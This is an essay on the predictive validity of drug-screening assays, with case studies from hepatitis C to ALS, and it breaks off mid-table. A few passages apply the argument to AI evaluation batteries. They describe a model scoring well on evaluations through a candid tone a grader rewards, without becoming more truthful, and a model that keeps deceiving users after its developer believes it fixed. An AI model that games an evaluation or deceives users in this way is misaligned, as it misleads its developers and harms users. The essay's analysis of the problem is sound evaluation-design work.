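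If each test passes its top tenth, candidates that pass the first test have an average true outcome 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, while those that pass both average 0.73. Paying for the second test therefore leaves the laboratory with worse candidates on average.

The minus sign appears whenever the second test's correlation with the outcome is lower than the product of the other two correlations, which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A small shortfall does not lower PPV, because candidates that pass both tests also tend to score higher on the first, but a large shortfall does.

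Agreement between two tests is therefore not evidence that either is valid. Scannell and Bosley recommend looking for tests that plausibly relate to the outcome but agree little with the tests already in use. However, few candidates do well on several unlike tests, so the laboratory has to screen many more.

Cancer researchers have argued over whether different collections of tumour cell lines give consistent results, and critics treat inconsistency as a fault. Scannell and colleagues point out that if the results are inconsistent, pooling them would be more useful for choosing drugs than if they agreed. This holds only if each collection's results are still informative about patients, since two tests can also disagree because one is mostly noise.

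The same reasoning applies to a battery of AI evaluations. Suppose the developer worries that her sales scenarios are too narrow and adds four more sets about used cars, insurance, holiday lets and phone contracts. The same team writes them in the same style, and the same language model grades them. An intervention that does well on one set will probably do well on all five, and she may count this as five separate confirmations. But if the grader tends to give higher scores to answers that sound candid, fine-tuning that teaches the model a candid tone will pass every set whether or not the model has become more truthful. If one of the sets measures little except tone, requiring a pass on it could lower the chance that the interventions she keeps are good.

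She would probably learn more from an evaluation built differently, such as one that compares a model's report on a programming task with what its code did. The results would agree less with her existing scores, and fewer interventions would pass every evaluation. The size of this problem in a real battery depends on how strongly its evaluations correlate with each other, which she can measure, and with behaviour in use, which is much harder to measure.

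### A hypothesis about the falling productivity of drug research

Scannell and Bosley built the model to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop while research tools improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug roughly doubled every nine years, rising nearly a hundredfold in all. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

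They propose that the average predictive validity of the tests in use has fallen, and that this offset the gains in speed. In their view, one cause is that researchers stop using good disease models once those models have led to good drugs. Models of stomach-acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective drugs that later became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep looking for more. Diseases with poor models remain uncured, so researchers keep using the poor models because they have nothing better.

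The other suspected cause is the industry's move to target-based screening, whose tests are further removed from patients. Scannell told Oxford University that it was unclear how much each cause had contributed.

The model shows that a modest fall in validity would be enough to cancel huge gains in throughput, but it doesn't show that validity fell, which remains a hypothesis. In support, Scannell and colleagues cite a survey of about 15,000 pairings of drug mechanism and disease, which found very high success rates for one class of stomach-acid drug and very low rates in cancer. The difference fits the hypothesis, but good cancer drugs may simply be rarer. They also point to the rise in drug approvals since about 2010, which others have partly attributed to work on genetically simple diseases that laboratories can model well.

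Scannell and Bosley reject the usual explanation, that earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries, partly because it risks being circular. People may conclude that the remaining discoveries are harder only because research has become harder. Scannell and Bosley's own hypothesis is open to much the same objection until somebody estimates the validity of older and newer tests without relying on how productive those tests were.

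### Why ρ is rarely known

Such estimates are hard to make because measuring ρ properly would require giving patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that scored badly. Companies give patients only the candidates that passed, so they don't learn how the rejected ones would have fared.

A test looks less predictive than it is when judged only on the candidates that reach patients, because their scores are all high and differ little from one another. Under the model, a test with a correlation of 0.8 across all candidates would have a correlation of only about 0.38 among its top-scoring 1%. A company that looked only at those candidates could easily conclude that an excellent test was poor.

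Predictive validity is hardest to measure where patients most need new drugs. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that where doctors have only a few weakly effective drugs, researchers can hardly use those drugs to determine how well an animal model predicts. Scannell and Bosley observe that by the time a field has enough good drugs to calibrate its tests, there is less reason to calibrate them. They accept that estimates of predictive validity will be educated guesses at best, but think an explicit guess is better than ignoring the question.

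### Other limits of the model

Scannell and Bosley's analysis assumes normal distributions. They repeated it with other distributions and report that the results were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in ways they could predict. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the documentation for the hiring software personnelSelectionUtility, which uses the same mathematics, warns users that normality is an assumption and recommends trying alternatives where real data are lopsided.

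The assumption matters most for the very highest scores, which are the ones a large screen selects. In the model, a higher score always means a higher expected outcome. In a real assay, a disproportionate share of the highest scores may come from compounds that exploit a quirk of the assay. The correlation among ordinary candidates would then overstate the expected outcome for a top-scoring compound. The model also holds ρ fixed during selection, whereas training an AI model against an evaluation can change ρ.

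Scannell and his co-authors also assume that good candidates are rare, less than about 10% of the total. This is reasonable for chemical compounds, but it needn't be true of changes to an AI model. A developer with a sensible idea for reducing deception may have an even chance of being right.

Taylor and Russell's tables show how much difference this makes. Suppose a developer tries twenty interventions at a time and keeps the one with the best score, which corresponds roughly to selecting the top 5%:

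| Share of interventions that are good | PPV at ρ = 0.4 | PPV at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 24% |
| 50% | 82% | 88% |

When half the interventions are good, even a mediocre evaluation picks a good one most of the time. Taylor and Russell made this point in response to psychologists of the 1930s, who had come to dismiss employment tests as nearly useless if their correlation with job performance was only 0.2 to 0.5. Their tables showed that hiring the top-scoring tenth of applicants on a test with a correlation of 0.5 could raise the share of satisfactory employees from 50% to 84%.

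Lowering predictive validity by 0.1 raises the share of bad choices by five or six percentage points in both rows. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a bad choice. In the second row, the share rises by half, from 12% to 18%. An employer may be able to tolerate that increase, but it is more serious if each bad choice is a model that keeps deceiving people after its developer believes she has fixed it.

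The share of good interventions also depends on where the developer sets the threshold b. Many of her interventions may qualify if "good" means that the model deceives its users somewhat less than before, but very few may if it means that the model almost never deceives anyone, however it is used. In the second case, she is much closer to a chemist with a large library and a doubtful assay.

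## Which assays led to working drugs, and why?

Predictive validity is hard to measure, but researchers can examine the assays behind working drugs. Phenotypic screens have led to effective drugs for hepatitis C, cystic fibrosis and spinal muscular atrophy. None of the initial screens closely resembled the disease. The hepatitis C assay contained only part of the virus, the cystic fibrosis screen began in engineered cells, and the spinal muscular atrophy screen used neither nerve nor muscle cells.

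### Hepatitis C: a virus that barely grew

The hepatitis C virus infects the liver and can cause scarring and cancer over many years. In the early 2000s the only licensed treatment combined injections of interferon with the drug ribavirin. It cleared the virus in about half of patients with genotype 1, the most common genetic type in the United States and western Europe. Many patients tolerated the treatment badly.

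Better drugs for hepatitis C were hard to find because the virus barely grew in the laboratory. According to a textbook chapter, *HCV Replicon Systems* (2006), infected cells in culture made so few copies of the virus, usually for so short a time, that only very sensitive tests could detect them. Researchers also tried putting the virus's genetic material directly into cells, but this never worked reliably, and they had trouble telling new copies from the material they had added.

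Volker Lohmann and his colleagues solved the problem in 1999 with a shortened hepatitis C genome. The full genome is a strand of RNA about 9,600 units long. An infected cell translates it into one long protein, which enzymes cut into at least ten smaller ones. Some of these form the virus particle, and others copy the RNA. Lohmann's group removed the genes for the particle and inserted a gene that protects cells from a toxic drug, G418. The result was a replicon, a piece of viral RNA that can copy itself inside a cell but can't produce a virus.

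The group put this RNA into Huh-7 cells, a human liver tumour line. The cells made the viral copying proteins, which copied the RNA into a complementary strand and then used that strand to make many new copies of the original. The researchers then added G418. Cells in which the RNA kept replicating also kept making the protective protein, so they survived while the others died. Only about one cell in a million grew into a colony, but each cell in those colonies held 1,000 to 5,000 copies of the RNA.

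Survivors were rare partly because the RNA usually needed a mutation before it could copy itself well in Huh-7 cells. One such mutation made colonies more than 10,000 times as common. Most of these mutations don't occur in viruses from patients, and they seem to harm the virus outside the dish. When researchers injected chimpanzees with full-length genomes carrying three of them, the genomes didn't cause a productive infection. A genome with just one of the three copied itself poorly, and within a week the virus in the animal's blood had reverted to the original sequence.

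The assay's system was a tumour cell carrying part of a virus that had adapted to the laboratory. It left out viral entry, the assembly and release of new particles, the immune system and liver disease. In *Characterization of Cell Lines Carrying Self-Replicating Hepatitis C Virus RNAs*, Pietschmann, Lohmann and colleagues (2001) grew replicon cells for more than a year and saw no signs of damage. But the assay needed no artificial stimulus, and its readout was the amount of viral copying, which a drug also has to stop in a patient.

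### From the replicon to daclatasvir

Most companies were looking for drugs against two viral enzymes: the NS3 protease, which cuts up the long protein, and the NS5B polymerase, which builds new RNA. Bristol-Myers Squibb wanted compounds that worked in some other way. *Chemical genetics strategy identifies an HCV NS5A inhibitor* (Gao, Nettles and colleagues, 2010) describes how the company screened more than a million compounds in replicon cells. The same test showed whether a compound killed the cells or stopped a related cattle virus, so the team could discard compounds that were toxic or not specific to hepatitis C. The team then tested the remaining compounds on the known viral enzymes and set aside any that blocked them.

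One of the remaining compounds, BMS-858, was weak but specific. The team found its target by looking for replicons that had become resistant to it. The resistance mutation changed one amino acid, at position 93, in a viral protein called NS5A. The virus needs NS5A to copy itself, but the protein has no known enzyme activity, so laboratories had no reaction to measure in a test tube. *Overview of HCV Life Cycle* concludes that biochemical assays could not have produced drugs of this class.

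Chemists turned BMS-858 into daclatasvir, which halves viral copying in the replicon at a concentration about 60,000 times lower. The drug did not seem to work only on the laboratory form of NS5A. The resistance mutations were in a different part of the protein from the many mutations there that had adapted replicons to Huh-7 cells, and daclatasvir also stopped a complete, infectious strain of the virus that researchers had by then learned to grow in cells.

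The first trial in patients assigned six people to each dose level. A day after a single 100 mg dose, the average amount of virus in the blood had fallen about 2,000-fold. In some patients, Gao and colleagues could sequence the remaining virus, and it had mutations at the same positions in NS5A as the resistant replicons. This is unusually direct evidence for a chain of translatability, because it suggests that the drug was stopping the virus in the same way in patients as in the dish.

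The trial had too few people at each dose to show whether the replicon had correctly predicted a difference in daclatasvir's effect between genotypes 1a and 1b. The drug was about five times more potent against replicons of genotype 1b than of 1a, and Gao and colleagues report a greater and longer fall in viral load in patients with 1b. The two longest responses were in patients with 1b, but a day after the 100 mg dose, the average fall was larger in those with 1a.

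One drug isn't enough to cure the infection, because the virus mutates quickly and resistant forms take over. Doctors therefore combine an NS5A inhibitor with drugs that act on other viral proteins. These combinations clear the virus in more than 90% of patients, according to Vincent and colleagues. The replicon also helped with the partner drugs. Scannell and colleagues describe research on direct-acting hepatitis C drugs as impractical before the replicon existed, because companies had no reliable way to test whether a compound stopped the virus copying itself inside a cell.

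Identifying the target, NS5A, didn't fully explain how the drug works. Vincent and colleagues point out that daclatasvir is effective even when NS5A molecules outnumber it by more than 1,000 to one. Gao and colleagues speculate that NS5A forms large complexes and that disrupting a few of its molecules may disable a whole complex. The company could develop the drug without fully understanding how it worked because it could measure the drug's effect on the virus directly, first in cells and then in blood.

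### Cystic fibrosis: from engineered cells to patients' cells

CFTR is a channel in the surface of cells that line the lungs, pancreas and other organs. It lets chloride out of the cell, and water follows. People with cystic fibrosis have faults in both copies of the CFTR gene, so their airways don't get enough fluid. This leads to chronic infection and inflammation, and the lungs gradually fail.

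Mutations damage the channel in different ways. G551D, which about 4 to 5% of patients carry, produces a channel that reaches the cell surface but rarely opens. The most common mutation, F508del, makes the protein misfold. Very little of it then reaches the surface, as *Correction of the F508del-CFTR protein processing defect in vitro* (2011) explains. The few channels that get there also open poorly, so *Rescue of DeltaF508-CFTR trafficking and gating* (2006) argued that the best treatment might have to repair both faults.

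Vertex ran its first screens in cell lines engineered to carry the CFTR channel, using a fluorescent dye that responds to the voltage change when chloride crosses the membrane. The cells were easy to grow in bulk, so Vertex could test a large library. The faulty gene was known, but the screen did not specify how a compound should repair the channel. Vincent and colleagues report that it found two kinds of drug: potentiators, which hold the channel open, and correctors, which work by an unexpected mechanism, helping the protein fold and reach the cell surface.

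Vertex then tested promising compounds on bronchial cells from patients' lungs. *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis* explains how such a test works. Researchers grow the cells as a sheet and measure the electrical current across it. They make the chloride concentration different on each side, block the sodium channels (which also carry current) and add forskolin, a chemical that switches CFTR on. The current then shows how much chloride passes through CFTR.

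These cells are an excellent system by the rule of 3, and the readout measures the function that patients lack. Forskolin is an artificial stimulus, but it activates the channel without injuring the cell. The cultures don't include bacteria, immune cells or the permanent damage in a patient's lungs.

Ivacaftor, a potentiator, raised chloride transport about tenfold in bronchial cells with one G551D gene and one F508del gene, to roughly half the normal level. People with cystic fibrosis have very salty sweat because the CFTR channel, which normally takes chloride back out of sweat, doesn't work properly, so a sweat test shows whether a drug has restored the channel. The first trial in patients enrolled 39 adults. In the eight who took 150 mg twice a day for 28 days, sweat chloride fell by a median of 59.5 millimoles per litre, from about 100. Their lung function also improved, but the groups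 were too small to distinguish the improvement from the change on placebo, and a larger trial later confirmed it.

The usual measure of lung function is the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for someone healthy of the same age, sex and height. The table compares gains on this measure with chloride transport in patients' cells:

| Drug | Mutation in the cells | Chloride transport (% of normal) | Gain in lung function in trials (percentage points) |
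|---|---|---|---|
| Ivacaftor | G551D and F508del | about 50 | about 10.6 |
| Lumacaftor | two copies of F508del | about 14 | no significant benefit |
| Lumacaftor and ivacaftor | two copies of F508del | 25 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Elexacaftor, tezacaftor and ivacaftor | two copies of F508del | 62 to 76 | about 14 |

The last trial result comes from patients with one copy of F508del. Patients with two copies probably had a similar total gain, because they gained about 10 points more on the triple combination than on tezacaftor and ivacaftor alone, and those two drugs had already produced a gain of about 4 points over placebo.

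The laboratory results ranked the treatments correctly, but four rows are far too few to estimate a correlation. The measurements also come from different laboratories, some using bronchial cells and others nasal cells.

### Where the cystic fibrosis assay was too hopeful

The treatments in the two middle rows of the table had disappointing results in patients. Lumacaftor, a corrector, clearly improved chloride transport in patients' cells, but on its own it didn't significantly help patients, and researchers couldn't detect the properly processed protein in samples from them. Ivacaftor raised chloride transport from about 4% to 16% of normal in cells from some people with two copies of F508del, but a trial in people with this genotype found no improvement in lung function.

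Combining the two drugs seemed sensible because lumacaftor would bring more channels to the surface and ivacaftor would hold them open. *Allosteric folding correction of F508del and rare CFTR mutants* reports that lumacaftor raised chloride transport from 9% to 25% of normal in nasal cells from five patients with two copies of F508del. The researchers added ivacaftor to the cells just before measuring, whereas patients take it twice a day for years.

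That difference in timing mattered. Several laboratories found that long exposure to ivacaftor makes the F508del protein less stable, which undoes part of lumacaftor's benefit. Ivacaftor doesn't have this effect on the G551D channel, so its earlier success didn't reveal the problem. The assay used the right cells and a good readout, but its dosing didn't match a patient's exposure to the drug. Horvath and colleagues include this kind of match among the considerations they add to the rule of 3.

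The forskolin may also have inflated the drugs' measured effect. In *Measurements of spontaneous CFTR-mediated ion transport without acute channel activation*, researchers gave lumacaftor and ivacaftor for 24 hours to nasal cells from patients with two copies of F508del. The drugs increased chloride transport more when the researchers then chemically activated the channel than when they didn't. Patients' airways don't receive forskolin, so the smaller increase may be closer to the drugs' effect in patients.

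*Impact of Airway Inflammation on the Efficacy of CFTR Modulators* presents evidence that points the opposite way. When researchers added inflammatory material from airways to bronchial cells from three or four donors, lumacaftor worked better, and long exposure to ivacaftor no longer cancelled its effect. If the same happens in inflamed lungs, clean cultures understate the benefit of these drugs, and the weak trial results need further explanation. The interaction with ivacaftor is well supported in cells, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to those results.

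The triple combination uses two correctors, elexacaftor and tezacaftor, with ivacaftor. In the nasal cells, it raised chloride transport to 76% of normal after brief exposure to ivacaftor and 62% after long exposure. Ivacaftor still interfered, but the correctors restored enough function that most of the benefit remained. The FDA approved the combination in 2019, and Vincent and colleagues say it can treat 90% of patients.

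### Approving a drug for new mutations from laboratory data

By 2017 the FDA trusted one version of the assay enough, because of the earlier trials, to use it in place of some new ones. Some CFTR mutations are so rare that a company could never recruit enough patients for a trial. In May of that year the FDA extended ivacaftor's approval from 10 mutations to 33, which made roughly 900 more people in the United States eligible. Vertex had put each mutation into rat thyroid cells and measured chloride transport with and without the drug. A mutation qualified if ivacaftor raised transport by at least 10% of the normal level.

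The FDA relied on engineered rat cells for this, although more lifelike human cells existed. The engineered cells have the advantage that batches differ only in the mutation, whereas patients' cells also differ in many other ways. Cells from people with very rare mutations are also hard to get.

Lumacaftor reached 14% of normal in patients' cells, above this threshold, and still failed on its own. The two figures can't be compared directly, though, because they come from different cells and different faults in the channel. The FDA also had results from people with other mutations, which showed how a response in the rat cells corresponded to benefit from ivacaftor.

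The decision used the assay to answer a narrow question, whether a drug already known to work on one faulty channel would work on another version of it. This illustrates a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which a test's results predict the real outcome. The rat cells could not have shown that an untried drug was safe or would reach the lungs.

Other researchers make a similar comparison for individual patients. They grow organoids from a small sample of a patient's rectum and add forskolin. Healthy organoids swell as fluid enters them, but organoids from people with cystic fibrosis don't swell unless a drug restores CFTR. Technology Networks reports a strong correlation between restored swelling and how individual patients respond to treatment. In one case it describes, a patient with an unusual pair of mutations had organoids that responded to lumacaftor and ivacaftor, and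 his symptoms later improved on the drugs. A member of the laboratory that ran the test reported this case, and a single success can't show how often the test is wrong.

### Spinal muscular atrophy: a crude assay close to the cause

Spinal muscular atrophy destroys motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles. In its severe form, type 1, 95% of untreated children die by 18 months. Patients lack a working copy of the SMN1 gene, so they make too little of the SMN protein that motor neurons need.

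Humans also have a nearly identical gene, SMN2, but it yields little usable protein because of an error in splicing. Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts up the RNA copy of a gene and joins the useful segments, called exons. With SMN2, the cell usually leaves out exon 7, and the resulting protein is unstable. A drug that made cells keep exon 7 would let patients produce full-length SMN protein from a gene they already have. (Moffat and his co-authors name the corrected gene as SMN1, which must be a slip, since the drugs act on SMN2.)

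Two groups independently screened for such a drug. One, from PTC Therapeutics, Roche and the SMA Foundation, found risdiplam's chemical family using HEK293 cells, a standard laboratory line derived from a human embryonic kidney. The researchers gave the cells an artificial gene that joined part of SMN2 to the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The cells made working luciferase only when they kept exon 7, so compounds that helped them keep it made them glow brighter.

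This assay does badly on two of the three parts of the rule of 3. Kidney cells have no obvious connection with a disease of motor neurons, and light from a firefly enzyme is only distantly related to a child's ability to breathe or sit. The assay does better on the third part, the stimulus, because it doesn't need one.

The assay worked because its readout measured the step that a treatment had to correct. There was already strong evidence that more SMN protein would help patients, since those with more copies of SMN2, and therefore more SMN protein, generally have milder disease. Kidney cells and motor neurons also splice RNA with largely the same machinery, so a compound that corrects SMN2 splicing in one will probably do so in the other.

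Novartis's screen provides a rough check on how much the choice of cell mattered. It used a similar reporter gene in a mouse cell line with some features of motor neurons, and it led to a compound called branaplam. Vincent and colleagues report that branaplam and risdiplam's family both bind at two sites around exon 7 and stabilise the contact between the RNA and part of the splicing machinery. The more and less relevant cells led to the same mechanism, which no earlier drug had used.

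The Novartis recount showed that reporter gene assays have a poor record. One such assay, for another genetic fault, led to ataluren, whose results scientists still dispute. Unlike most reporter gene assays, the SMN2 assays used a reporter containing the piece of the gene that goes wrong in patients' cells.

The researchers still had to check what the kidney cells left out, so they tested compounds on patients' own cells and then in mice with a severe form of the disease. The treated mice moved better and lived longer. Neither the reporter nor those tests revealed the retinal damage that a long study in monkeys found with RG7800, an earlier compound from the same programme. Roche stopped the RG7800 trial because of that finding and replaced the compound with risdiplam.

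Healthy people also have SMN2, so Roche could see in its first trial of healthy volunteers that risdiplam changed the splicing of the gene in their blood. In a later trial of 41 infants with type 1 disease, 12 could sit without support for at least five seconds after a year of treatment, which untreated infants with type 1 never learn to do. By then, trials of another drug, nusinersen, had shown that correcting SMN2 splicing helps patients, but doctors have to inject nusinersen into the spinal fluid. The FDA approved risdiplam, which patients take by mouth, in 2020.

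Branaplam never reached the market. Novartis stopped developing it for spinal muscular atrophy in 2021, when other treatments were available. Vincent and colleagues listed it among the successes of phenotypic screening a year later. Novartis had noticed that branaplam also alters the splicing of the gene behind Huntington's disease and lowers the amount of protein the gene makes, so the company began a trial in patients with that disease. It stopped giving them the drug in 2022 after some showed signs of nerve damage. It is unclear whether changes in the splicing of other genes caused the damage, but an assay that measures a single gene would not have detected those changes.

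### What the programmes had in common

In each programme, researchers knew the cause of the disease before they designed the screen. The hepatitis C virus and the CFTR gene were identified in 1989, and the SMN1 gene in 1995. Researchers could therefore choose a readout close to the cause (viral copying, chloride transport or the splicing of exon 7) without knowing what a useful compound would bind to. When a compound improves such a readout, fewer things can go wrong between the assay and the patient than when it improves a late consequence of the disease, such as cell death.

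An assay can be crude in many ways and still work if its readout is close to the cause of the disease. Scannell and colleagues note that a simplified system can perform very well if it reproduces the relevant biology, and the replicon and the splicing reporter both did. Lifelike cells were probably more useful for F508del than for those two targets, because a corrector has to change how a cell folds and disposes of a protein, and this may differ between cell types. Even so, the results in patients' cells overestimated how well lumacaftor would work in patients.

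The companies could also check the same causal step early in people. Daclatasvir lowered the virus in the blood within a day, and ivacaftor lowered sweat chloride within two weeks. Lumacaftor alone barely changed sweat chloride, so Vertex learned from a small trial that the drug did much less in patients than in cultured cells. Without that measurement, the company would have had to wait for changes in lung function, and it would have been harder to tell whether the drug had failed to restore the channel or the lungs were too damaged to benefit.

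People study these programmes because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. We would need to count the programmes that had a known cause and a readout close to it but still failed to estimate how much those two features improve the odds. Neither the reviews by Vincent and colleagues nor those by Scannell and colleagues include that count. The diseases also have unusually simple causes, each a single virus or faulty gene. A team working on depression can't choose a readout close to the cause, because nobody has established the cause.

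## Why did treatments that worked in the assay fail in patients?

Most drug programmes fail, and researchers have examined some failures closely enough to explain why the assay results did not hold in patients. In stroke research, animals received drugs within minutes of the injury, but patients received them hours later. Cancer drugs chosen for their effect on fast-growing cells helped mainly people with fast-growing cancers. In a mouse model of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), most published drug effects were probably due to chance. Ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, seems to have scored well because it acted on the enzyme that produced the assay's signal.

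### Stroke: ten minutes against five hours

In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery starves part of the brain of oxygen. A drug could help by clearing the clot or by keeping the starved cells alive (neuroprotection). Researchers know what causes the injury and can reproduce it by blocking an artery in a rat, so animal tests ought to have predicted which drugs would help patients.

Scannell and colleagues quote a 2007 review by Sena and colleagues, which counted at least 883 drugs with some evidence of efficacy in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in patients and had unequivocal evidence of benefit for two: aspirin, which helps prevent clots, and alteplase (tPA), which dissolves them.

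The record for neuroprotection alone is worse. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 phase III trials of 34 treatments, with a median of about 670 patients. The drug and the control treatment did not differ significantly in 43 trials. The drug did worse in two and better in one, which tested NXY-059. A larger, later trial of NXY-059 did not confirm the benefit. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 40 trials of a useless drug will appear to favour it, so one success in 46 is roughly what we would expect if none of the drugs worked.

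In animal experiments, researchers gave tirilazad much sooner after a stroke than in the clinical trials. The median delay between the start of the stroke and treatment was 10 minutes across 19 published animal studies, compared with 5 hours in the failed human trials. Tirilazad may well protect a rat's brain in the first few minutes, but hardly any patient could receive it that early, because somebody has to notice the stroke and get the patient to hospital. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* lists tirilazad among the drugs that increased the risk of death in trials. For some drugs, according to *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials*, researchers treated the animals before blocking the artery.

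Most animal studies measured the volume of damaged tissue, whereas the main human trials measured how well patients recovered their abilities. A small area of damage can disable someone badly if it affects speech or movement, so a drug that shrinks the damage doesn't necessarily improve recovery. Toxicity also limited the doses patients could take. Oxygen-starved neurons become overexcited, which helps to kill them, but many drugs that calm them are toxic to the heart or brain.

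Apart from these faults in method, the animals themselves differed from the patients. Many were young, healthy males, while most stroke patients are elderly. White matter, the brain's wiring, makes up about half of the human brain but less than 10% of a rat's. Some anaesthetics used in the experiments also seem to protect the brain, which could make an untreated stroke look milder or add to a drug's effect.

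It is hard to say how much each difference contributed. *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, which cover stroke experiments in rodents, hold that rodents and humans share most of the processes by which a stroke damages the brain. If so, the main fault lay in the protocol, and better experiments on the same animals could work. Alteplase gives this view some support, since it works within about 3 hours of a stroke in well-conducted mouse studies and within about 4.5 hours in patients. But alteplase dissolves clots, so its success is weak evidence about whether a rat's neurons respond to protective drugs as human neurons do.

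Researchers disagree about whether alteplase counts as a success for animal models. *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* credits animal experiments with predicting its benefit, its risk of bleeding and its loss of effect when treatment is delayed. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* says that doctors tried such drugs in stroke because they had worked in heart attacks, and that animal studies helped only to set the dose. Both accounts could be right, since a model can predict an outcome correctly even if no one relied on the prediction. In judging the model's predictive validity, whether the animal and patient results match matters more than why doctors tried the drug.

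Stroke treatment has improved since 2007, mostly through better ways to reopen the artery. Doctors can now thread a device into it and pull the clot out, a procedure called thrombectomy. Neuroprotection has made much less progress. *Ischemic Stroke, Lessons from the Past towards Effective Preclinical Models* notes that regulators in some countries, such as China, have approved neuroprotective drugs, but that few have reached clinical practice. Trials now take account of whether blood flow has returned. One such trial, ESCAPE-NA1, tested the drug nerinetide in patients having a thrombectomy and found no significant benefit on its main outcome.

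Academic and industrial researchers have drawn up standards for animal experiments, known as the STAIR criteria. *The Next Step in the Treatment of Stroke* mentions poor adherence to them as one possible explanation for the long run of failures. This is plausible, but nobody will know whether following the criteria is enough until a protective drug passes tests that meet them and then works in a large trial.

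### Cancer: drugs for the tumours that grow like cell lines

Cancer researchers spent decades testing drugs on fast-growing cells because those were the cells laboratories could maintain. According to Scannell and colleagues, the resulting drugs worked well in the minority of cancers that resemble those cells. The assays' domain of validity was much narrower than the range of diseases companies used them for.

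The first group, cytotoxic drugs, poison cells and do most harm to those that are dividing. They began with the observation that mustard gas lowered people's white blood cell counts. This led doctors in 1942 to treat a leukaemia patient, with encouraging results. Chemists then refined the drugs by testing them on fast-growing cancer cells in dishes or in rodents. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds against two mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it switched to a panel of 60 human cancer cell lines.

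The assays were mostly short experiments on cells that divided fast and died easily. Real cancers vary in both respects. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. In a slow tumour, few cells are dividing at any moment, so a cytotoxic drug may do more damage to fast-dividing healthy tissue than to the tumour. Many of these drugs work by damaging DNA, which causes cells to destroy themselves, and cancers differ in how readily their cells do this. Cytotoxic drugs cured many cases of childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, but gave most patients with advanced cancer little benefit.

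This pattern could mean that the assays selected drugs for the wrong cancers. A simpler explanation is that drugs that poison dividing cells can only work well against fast-growing cancers, whatever assay finds them. The history of mustard gas slightly supports the simpler explanation, because the first of these drugs was found through an effect in people rather than an assay, and its early success was still in leukaemia. If so, a slow-growing cell model would have prevented many failed trials but would not have produced a cytotoxic drug for colon cancer.

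The second group of drugs targets oncogenes, genes that drive cells to multiply when the genes are mutated or overactive. Imatinib, approved in 2001 for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, made this approach famous. The theory of cancer had changed a great deal by then, but the models had changed less. Researchers still relied on fast-growing cells in dishes and mice, and measured tumour growth over periods as short as 35 days.

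The main weakness of these models was that the cells in a standard line are genetically alike, so a drug that blocks the gene driving one cell's growth will probably stop them all. Most advanced tumours contain several populations of cells with different mutations, and a drug that kills one population leaves the others to grow.

Scannell and colleagues cite a 2010 mouse experiment that directly tested whether treatment works less well on more varied tumours. Researchers gave mice a cancer driven by one gene that they could switch off, and engineered the animals' chromosomes to be unstable so that the tumours became more varied. Switching off the gene then lost most of its benefit. This is better evidence than comparing different cancers, because the researchers changed one feature of the model and saw the treatment's effect change.

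Imatinib shows the same limit within a single disease. It usually works while the leukaemia cells are nearly identical, but stops working once the disease has progressed to a genetically varied form. Marquart, Chen and Prasad estimated in 2018 that about 5% of US patients with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from a drug of this kind.

Pieces of patients' tumours grafted into mice look more realistic, but they have some of the same problem. A graft has about a thousandth of the volume of even a small operable tumour, so it can't contain much of the tumour's variety. Often, most fragments fail to grow, and in those that do grow, cells that were rare in the patient may take over.

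Scannell and colleagues argue that a formal assessment of the models would at least have shown companies where their drugs were likely to fail, since doctors had known from the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate predicts its response to cytotoxic drugs. That is easier to see now that we know which of the many differences between a cell line and a tumour mattered. They also suggest that a company whose animal models are uninformative could spend less on them without losing much useful information, since regulators allow early cancer trials with relatively little evidence of efficacy in animals.

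### ALS: drug effects that chance could produce

ALS kills the nerve cells that control muscles, causing paralysis. About 3% of cases come from mutations in a gene called SOD1. The standard mouse model carries about 23 copies of a mutated human SOD1 gene and dies of a similar disease at around 134 days. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one of the treatments, riluzole, had worked in patients, and it extends life by perhaps two months.

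The ALS Therapy Development Institute, a laboratory in Massachusetts, expected to reproduce some of these results and use them as positive controls. Over five years it tested more than 70 drugs in 18,000 mice across 221 studies, and none of the drugs had a statistically significant effect on survival. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (Scott, Kranz and colleagues, 2008) tries to explain why these results differed from the earlier ones.

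They started with the records of 5,429 mice and found several things besides treatment that changed how long a mouse appeared to survive with ALS:

- About 10% of the mice died of something else, such as an infection or an injury from an injection, at an average of 100 days.
- Another 2.6% had lost some copies of the SOD1 gene and lived for about 195 days. A father could pass this loss on to many of his offspring.
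- Littermates tended to die at similar ages.
- Females lived about four days longer than males.

If a laboratory by chance puts a few long-lived brothers with fewer gene copies into the treated group, that group's average survival will rise even if the drug does nothing. In a large study, such accidents mostly cancel out, but about 60% of the published studies used only five to ten mice per group.

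To measure the problem, Scott and colleagues wrote a program that drew untreated mice at random from their records, labelled some "treated" and the others "control", and compared the two groups' average survival. They repeated this thousands of times. With four mice per group and no exclusions, the averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of the simulated studies, and about half of those differences would have looked like a benefit. Excluding mice that had died of other causes or had too few gene copies cut the 58% to 36%, and matching littermates cut it to 30%. With both exclusions and at least 24 matched mice per group, differences this large almost disappeared.

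Scott and colleagues then compared 81 published effects with the range that chance could produce in groups of the same size. Of these, 69 fell within it. For 24 of the 69, this depends on assuming that the original researchers had not made the two exclusions. Most of the papers did not discuss exclusions, so the assumption is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. A result within the range of chance could also be real, so the laboratory repeated some of the studies with larger groups. The table shows six of the eight drugs that it retested:

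| Drug | Published gain in lifespan | Mice per group | Gain in the retest | Mice per group |
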